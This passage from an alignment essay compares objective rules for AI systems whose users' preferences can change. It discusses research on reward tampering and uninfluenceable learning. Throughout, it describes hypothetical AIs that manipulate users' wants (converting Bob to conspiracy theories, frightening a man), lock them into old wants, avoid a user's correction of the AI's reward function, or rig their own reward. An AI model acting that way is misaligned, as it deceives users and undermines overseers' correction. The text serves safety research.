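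An AI that satisfies premise 1 resembles the self-predicting calculator. It tries to match what people want with what exists, and it can do so by changing either. Yudkowsky thinks people are more like the arithmetic calculator. Someone who wonders what she should do is asking something like how to keep her friends from harm, or how everyone could have more fun. If she were asking only what she would end up deciding, any decision would be right once she had made it.

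The difficulty, he says, is that the arithmetic calculator can't read its own question, which is extremely complicated and exists only in its wiring. A calculator that wanted to build an AI would therefore have to get the AI to examine the wiring and answer the question it found there. It would be much easier to build an AI that aimed for a match between its answers and whatever the calculator happened to be asking, but that AI could succeed by rewiring the calculator.

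Similarly, a designer can't write down everything Alice cares about, so he has to direct the AI to Alice herself. If the AI always consults her current wants, it has a reason to change them. The designer can avoid this by having it consult the wants she had at one fixed time, because it can't change that standard.

However, people's opinions can change while the question they are trying to answer stays fixed. Yudkowsky accepts that moral arguments can change people's most basic values, and even their views about which arguments count, provided that the changes grow out of the same starting point. Recording Alice's present opinions is fairly easy, but recording the question she is trying to answer is much harder.

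### Scoring by initial wants

The simplest fixed standard is what the person wanted at the start. Initial-wants scoring adds up

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … (H terms in all)

where θ₀ is the person's state of mind before the AI does anything. Real-time scoring uses θₜ, her state of mind at each step, instead of θ₀. Since the AI's first action comes after θ₀, nothing it does can affect which reward function judges the result.

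Suppose the worried Alice gives healthy dinners 2 points and burgers 1. Thirty healthy dinners score 60. If the assistant spends three evenings persuading her and then orders 27 burgers, it scores only 27 by her original points, although the new Alice would have given the burgers 270. In the break-even formula, v′ falls from 10 to 1, which is less than v, so no horizon is long enough for the change to raise the total score.

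Everitt and colleagues study the same idea for an AI's own reward function. They trace it to a 2007 proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for software that can rewrite any part of its own code. At step k, the software judges its simulated future by the reward function it has at that moment:

R(Sₜ; Θₖ), summed over all later steps t

Here Sₜ is the state of the world at step t and Θₖ is the setting of the reward function at step k. An ordinary system would use Θₜ, the setting in force at step t. Schmidhuber's design removes the direct gain from rewriting the function, because it doesn't use the rewritten version to evaluate the plan.

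Judging outcomes by the current reward function doesn't always make an agent indifferent to changes in that function, as Everitt and colleagues show with a variation on their rocks and diamonds example. The agent's reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, but a user will correct it to reward diamonds if the agent passes her. An agent that follows its current function and foresees the correction avoids the user, because the correction would stop it from pursuing rocks. An agent that plans as if it would always have its current goal has no reason to avoid her, and ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

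That last result assumes that the reward function doesn't directly affect the rest of the world. This is reasonable for a reward function stored in a file but false for a person's wants, because people act on them. If Alice began to tire of her diet, she might go out and buy a burger. An assistant that served her initial wants would therefore have a reason to stop her from tiring of the diet, even if it planned as if its own goal would never change.

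Carroll and colleagues find the same incentive in their Overcooked example. A player who starts out enjoying only plates might pick up an onion because it is on her way and would help with the soup. Delivering it would give her a taste for onions, and she would then prefer a way of working that involved fewer plates. The robot blocks the onions under initial-wants scoring to keep her from developing that taste, whereas under real-time scoring it blocked the plates to encourage it.

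### Lock-in and the choice of date

Carroll and colleagues use the term "reward lock-in" for when an AI holds someone to old wants like this. They give the example of Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences once and is then trained to satisfy them. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

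Bob would have the same problem if he were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first met him. Initial-wants scoring would favour showing him conspiracy theories forever. If he returned to his old views, the AI would convert him again.

The designer could update the record, perhaps by asking Bob what he wants every January. But a converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories, so the new record would lock him in just as the old one did. Updates can also restore the AI's incentive to change wants. If the AI adds up its score over several years, with each year judged by the wants recorded that January, it can accept a low score in the first year to have wants that are easier to satisfy on record for the second. This is real-time scoring in year-long steps. An AI that planned only as far as the next update wouldn't have this incentive, but it would also ignore any later harm.

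The date on which the AI records a person's wants also matters. Alice may have loved burgers until a doctor warned her about her heart and she decided to diet. An assistant that recorded her wants before the appointment would judge outcomes by her love of burgers, while one that recorded them the day after would judge outcomes by her wish to diet.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Tom McCabe raised a more extreme case, in which some outside power had reprogrammed everyone to like murder, including being murdered. An AI could then serve the new wants, forcibly stop people from acting on them, or restore the old ones. Another commenter favoured restoring the old wants and refused to take the moral arguments of murder-lovers seriously. McCabe replied that someone born in 1800 might have dismissed modern arguments against slavery in the same way. The older wants are a better guide in the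 murder case but a worse one in the slavery case, so a rule that always favours older wants, or always favours newer ones, will get one of the cases wrong.

Toby Ord asked whether someone whose preferences change means something different by "I should" before and after the change, or is mistaken at one of those times. If she is mistaken, there must be some standard other than her preferences at either time. A designer who wanted to use that standard would have to find out what it was.

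### The poet who hates poetry

Initial-wants scoring can also favour changing someone's wants. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, who wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate the life.

Under initial-wants scoring, the assistant should get Derek to become a poet and then encourage him endlessly to remain one. The ambitious Derek, whose wants set the score, approves of every day of the poet's life, even though Derek rates each day −10 once he is living it. Carroll and colleagues point out that this rating could be as low as we like without affecting the assistant's choice.

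The AI doesn't gain from Derek's aversion to poetry, which just comes with the life he wanted. In another of their examples, which they admit is rather implausible, the AI changes what someone wants to satisfy what he wanted before. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, which gives him a score of −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can get him to aim for three units by making him anxious about dehydration, so he drinks two. This outcome scores a perfect 0 by his initial wants but −5 by the wants he has once he is anxious, because he is worried and still misses his target.

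Some people would defend the assistant because Derek has already said he would accept unhappiness for the sake of poetry, and a good friend might encourage him to try. But if he spent ten years hating it and begged to stop, initial-wants scoring would give his begging no weight.

### Letting the final self judge

A designer who finds this unacceptable might let the later person judge instead. Final-wants scoring replaces θ₀ with θ_H, the person's state of mind at the end:

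R_θ_H(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ_H(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … (H terms in all)

The reason is that people usually understand their lives better in retrospect. A student who resented her piano lessons may be glad as an adult that someone made her practise.

But this rule lets the AI shape the wants by which it is judged. Once the assistant has soothed Alice, she approves of the burgers, and her final wants also determine how the soothing itself scores. Real-time scoring at least lets Alice, while still worried, rate the evenings on which the assistant is persuading her. Under final-wants scoring, her opinion at that stage counts only if she still holds it at the end.

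In Bob's case, final-wants scoring uses the converted Bob's wants to judge even the first conspiracy theory, which therefore scores 100 instead of the original Bob's −100. Over three steps, converting him scores 300 and doing nothing scores 30. Conversion scores higher even over a single step, by 100 to 10.

Under final-wants scoring, the best plan for Derek is to encourage him until the last step and then stop, presumably because his ambition then returns and he looks back with approval on all the poetry he hated writing. Carroll and colleagues think final-wants scoring most closely matches the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback.

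### Wants as they would have been without the AI

Another rule uses the do-nothing baseline to judge outcomes by the wants a person would have developed without the AI. At each step t, the score is

Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

An outcome's score is the average of the ratings the person's possible selves would give it, weighted by the probability that she would have become each of them if the AI had done nothing. In the simulated recommender, the penalty on shifts the recommender induced in users' preferences used a version of this idea.

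Suppose that without the assistant, there is a 30% chance that Alice would have stopped worrying about her diet by June. If she is still worried, she rates burgers 1, and if not, she rates them 10. Either way, she rates healthy dinners 2. In June, a burger scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7, and a healthy dinner scores 2. Soothing Alice wouldn't raise the 30%, so the assistant has no direct reason to do it. Unlike initial-wants scoring, this rule accounts for the chance that she would have changed her mind without the assistant. But the rule favours burgers even though she would probably still have wanted to diet, because her preference between the two meals would be much stronger if she had stopped worrying.

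The rule doesn't help Derek, who would have remained ambitious if the assistant had left him alone. It also fails with clickbait, because the baseline user sees only ordinary news and so keeps her trust and her higher ratings for clickbait. The recommender therefore shows clickbait every time, although the real user soon becomes disillusioned.

People's wants might also have developed badly without the AI. If a man would have become a compulsive gambler, his later life would be judged by a gambler's wants, and an AI that helped him avoid gambling would get no credit for improving his wants.

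The ban on shifting wants that Carroll and colleagues examined is stricter. It keeps real-time scoring but allows only policies under which wants follow the do-nothing baseline:

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

This constraint protects both Bob and Derek, but an AI could usually meet it only by doing nothing. An assistant would break the constraint if one of its recipes happened to give Alice a taste for lentils. The designer could allow small differences, but a capable AI would use the allowance for whichever changes raised its score most.

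### Giving one set of wants authority

The designer could also pick one state of mind, θ*, and judge everything by R_θ*. People often think about addiction this way, when they side with a smoker's wish to quit over his wish for a cigarette. θ* may be a state of mind the person never reaches.

The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004). Roughly, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky applies the idea to humanity as a whole, but it can also apply to one person. It fits his example of the arithmetic calculator, because the AI would try to work out the answer to a question people are already asking but can't fully state.

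Extrapolating from people's wants, if it worked, would avoid the worst effects of lock-in. An AI that extrapolated from the views of someone in 1800 might reject slavery, even if that person didn't. The AI also couldn't raise its score by making people easier to please, as long as it extrapolated from wants it hadn't affected.

That condition again raises the problem of which date to use. McCabe asked whether the AI should extrapolate once, from the people alive when it started, or keep recalculating as people changed. If it recalculated, someone who changed people enough could change the result. One commenter thought the AI would use its previous morality to decide what to do about people who had been reprogrammed. McCabe replied that he was asking what the AI should do, not what it would do.

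Nobody can observe an extrapolated self either. Carroll and colleagues compare the proposal to "ideal observer" theories in ethics, which judge actions by how a fully informed and impartial person would react. The philosopher Roderick Firth thought such an observer would have to be omniscient. A designer has to choose which improvements to imagine, and different choices may lead to different wants. Even a correct choice would not rule out a case like Derek's, in which the life that θ* favours produces someone who hates it.

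### Acting only when every self gains

Carroll and colleagues propose another rule that doesn't require choosing between selves. They call a policy π "unambiguously desirable" if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ the person could reach

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of the policy as judged by state of mind θ. In other words, no version of the person would rather the AI had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another.

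For example, suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but every version of Taylor thinks staying undecided is the worst outcome. The AI may therefore encourage either career. It only compares two plans from the point of view of one self at a time, so it never has to decide whether a point on the cook's scale equals a point on the teacher's.

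The drawback is that every reachable self has a veto. The original Bob vetoes conspiracy theories, so the AI does nothing. The tired Diana objects to being nudged off her sofa, so the AI doesn't nudge her. The rule also becomes stricter as the AI becomes more capable. An AI that could turn Alice into someone who hated vegetables would need that person's approval before cooking any, even if it never intended to create her.

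The rule can also permit influence that looks like manipulation. In the water example, it allows the AI to frighten the man into drinking more, because every version of him wants him to drink more than he does and none rates the outcome lower because of the method. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether this is acceptable.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew takes a more permissive approach in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). His question is how a person should decide when her values will change, and he proposes a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. An AI could use the same kind of average:

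w₁ × EU_θ₁(π) + w₂ × EU_θ₂(π) + …

where the weights add up to 1. This avoids vetoes, and a self who cares a great deal can outweigh one who barely minds. But the scores have to be on a common scale, and somebody has to choose the weights.

In Bob's case, the AI's choice depends on how much weight each self gets. If the AI always shows him conspiracy theories, the original Bob rates the outcome −100 per step and the converted Bob rates it 100. If it does nothing, the original Bob rates the outcome 10 and the converted Bob rates it −100. When both selves count whatever happens, the AI leaves Bob alone only if the original has more than about 65% of the weight. If a designer instead counts only the selves who would exist under each plan, doing nothing scores 10, and the original Bob needs only more than 45% of the weight.

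Weighting each self by how long it lasts doesn't protect the original Bob. If the AI converts him in the first step, he judges only that step, so he gets half the weight over two steps and a third over three. With three or more steps, the AI converts him, just as it does under real-time scoring. The weights can protect him only if they don't depend on which selves the AI brings about.

### Path-specific objectives

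The rules so far specify whose wants to use when judging the outcome. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a training method that ignores any benefit the AI gets through changes in people's wants. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A user's preferences are one example.

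For Alice's assistant, the method would work as follows:

1. The designer marks her tastes as delicate and treats the rest of the situation, such as her budget and the contents of the fridge, as ordinary.
2. The designer chooses a default policy, such as answering her requests and doing nothing else, and estimates how her tastes would develop under it.
3. For each action the assistant might take, a simulation works out the consequences for everything else, while her tastes follow the default course whatever the assistant does.
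4. The simulated result is the action's score, and training favours actions that score well.

The score for action a is U(a, Z_ā), where Z_ā is how the delicate part would develop under the default action ā. A soothing message would actually lead to burgers that Alice rates 10. But the simulation uses her state under the default action, in which she is still worried, so the burgers score 1 and the message adds nothing to the score.

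This goes further than judging outcomes by the wants Alice would have if the assistant did nothing. The simulation also leaves out anything she would do because her wants had changed, so the assistant gets no credit for making her a keener cook or getting her to visit burger bars less often. This removes the assistant's reason to stop her from changing her mind, a reason it still has when outcomes are judged by her initial wants.

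Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can barge him into a river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10 points. The researchers mark the person's position as delicate and hold it fixed in the simulation. Barging doesn't clear the short path there, so the agent takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, because his new position becomes the starting point for its next decision.

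The default course in step 2 can be hard to estimate. Simulating a trustworthy policy is the most principled way, but the designer could also use a rule for how tastes normally drift, or assume that they stay the same. Experiments alone generally can't supply the answer beyond a single step, because they would have to show what happens when the assistant sends a message but Alice's tastes develop as if it hadn't, which never occurs. The designer therefore needs a simulator or further assumptions.

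The method also removes only the incentive to change people's wants, which may change anyway. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, with ten types of user and ten types of article. All three ways of estimating the default course slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it. They caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. The simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate recommendations caused more because they showed users the same topics repeatedly.

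The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part of the world is what the researchers call "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions. But they also note that a recommender designed only to interest a user will show him articles that radicalise him, if those are the ones he finds most interesting. Derek may be in the same position. If the assistant can get him to write poetry without relying on any change in his wants, his later misery is a side effect, and the method doesn't count it.

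### Learning that the AI cannot steer

A designer may not know what Alice wants at any date, in which case the AI has to learn it. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the AI doesn't control. The AI's experience then serves only as evidence:

P(R | history) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

where R is a possible reward function and each μ is a way the world might be.

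In their example of the child choosing a career, learning is uninfluenceable if both parents would give the same answer, because asking either of them only reveals that answer.

Disagreement between the parents can cause problems even when neither is more likely to say "banker". In one of the paper's simulations, all four combinations of answers are equally likely, so the agent can't shift the average result. It asks the father because he is nearer, and expects to earn 5.2. If the mother's answer is correct, it actually averages only 2.45, because it pursues the wrong career whenever the parents disagree. An agent that treats the mother's answer as the standard walks further to ask her and earns 5.0.

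Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, and explain the idea with an envelope. An AI told to maximise the reward function that someone put in an envelope an hour ago can't change that function. If it is told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own reward function and put it in. If it is told to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope in an hour had nobody switched the AI on, it can still insert a note, but the note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

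To apply this to Alice, the designer first picks a default policy, such as leaving the assistant off. For each possible world, he defines the correct reward function as the one the learning process would have learned under that policy. The assistant then uses everything it observes to work out which world it is in. Alice saying in June that she loves burgers is good evidence of what she would have wanted under the default policy only if the assistant didn't spend May persuading her.

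Everitt and colleagues point out several weaknesses. An AI that can't alter the standard it is trying to learn may still be too eager to learn it, and might interrogate people forcefully. It can also ignore real corrections. Suppose Alice meets a doctor on a trip the AI booked, and the doctor convinces her that she needs more iron. If she would never have met him otherwise, her new preference doesn't count towards the standard.

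The AI could instead infer Alice's true preferences directly from what she says and does, as Russell's uncertain machine would. But Everitt and colleagues warn that Boltzmann rationality, the usual assumption about how choices reflect wants, may not hold for someone the AI has tampered with.

Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that the designer of any uninfluenceable learning process must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking Alice and what counts as a reply. If people can modify the process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable.

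### How the rules compare

The table lists what each rule would do with Bob and Derek as they are at the start, over a horizon of at least three steps.

| Rule | Whose wants judge | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Rewards easier wants |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Ignores later harm |
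| Initial wants | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Lock-in |
| Final wants | The person's at the end | Converts him | Encourages poetry, then stops | The AI chooses its judge |
| Do-nothing wants | The person's without the AI | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | No credit for better wants |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, with no shifts allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often does nothing |
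| Privileged wants | One chosen self's | Depends on the self | Depends on the self | Someone must choose |
| Every self gains | All reachable selves' | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often does nothing |
| Weighted selves | An average | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights | Needs weights and a common scale |
| Path-specific | The default course's | Leaves him alone | Depends on what is delicate | Allows side effects |
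| Uninfluenceable learning | Those the AI would have learned by default | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | May ignore real changes of mind |

The last two rows assume that the default is to do nothing.

### Must every rule fail?

Each of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare either sometimes permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. In five examples, they label the best policy under each objective as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. By these labels, which they invite readers to dispute, constrained real-time scoring and the rule that every self must gain never produce an undesirable policy. The objection to both is that the best policy under them is nearly always to do nothing. For a designer who mainly fears an AI that changes what people want, too much caution is a much better failure than undesirable influence.

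The examples probably exaggerate how cautious the AI would have to be. Bob's AI can only show him conspiracy theories or do nothing, whereas a real assistant could also book him a dentist's appointment, which most versions of Bob would be glad of. Having such options helps less when the AI is very powerful, because the more kinds of person it could turn Bob into, the more likely it is that one of them would object to the appointment.

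The same paper also makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on the list of eight. Bob's case and Diana's have the same numbers, so any rule based only on those numbers must treat them alike. If we think the AI should leave Bob alone but get Diana off the sofa, no such rule can be right about both, including any we might add to the list. Someone who thinks the AI should leave both of them alone can avoid this argument, but would have to give up much useful coaching.

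The argument still allows rules that use more information. Such a rule could consider, for example, that Bob might object to how the AI converted him, while Diana might be grateful for a push. Carroll and colleagues' model can't directly express this because its reward functions don't score the change from one state of mind to another, and they suggest adding such a score. Limits on how a system may change people, such as those in *Constructive Alignment*, also use this kind of information, but they need a test of which changes are legitimate.

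Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self counts. A friend who encouraged Derek to write would probably notice that he was miserable and suggest that he stop. But friends don't usually search thousands of plans for the one that scores best by some rule, and few of them could fundamentally change what Derek wants. An AI that could do both would need a more exact rule than a friend does, or a limit on how hard it searched.
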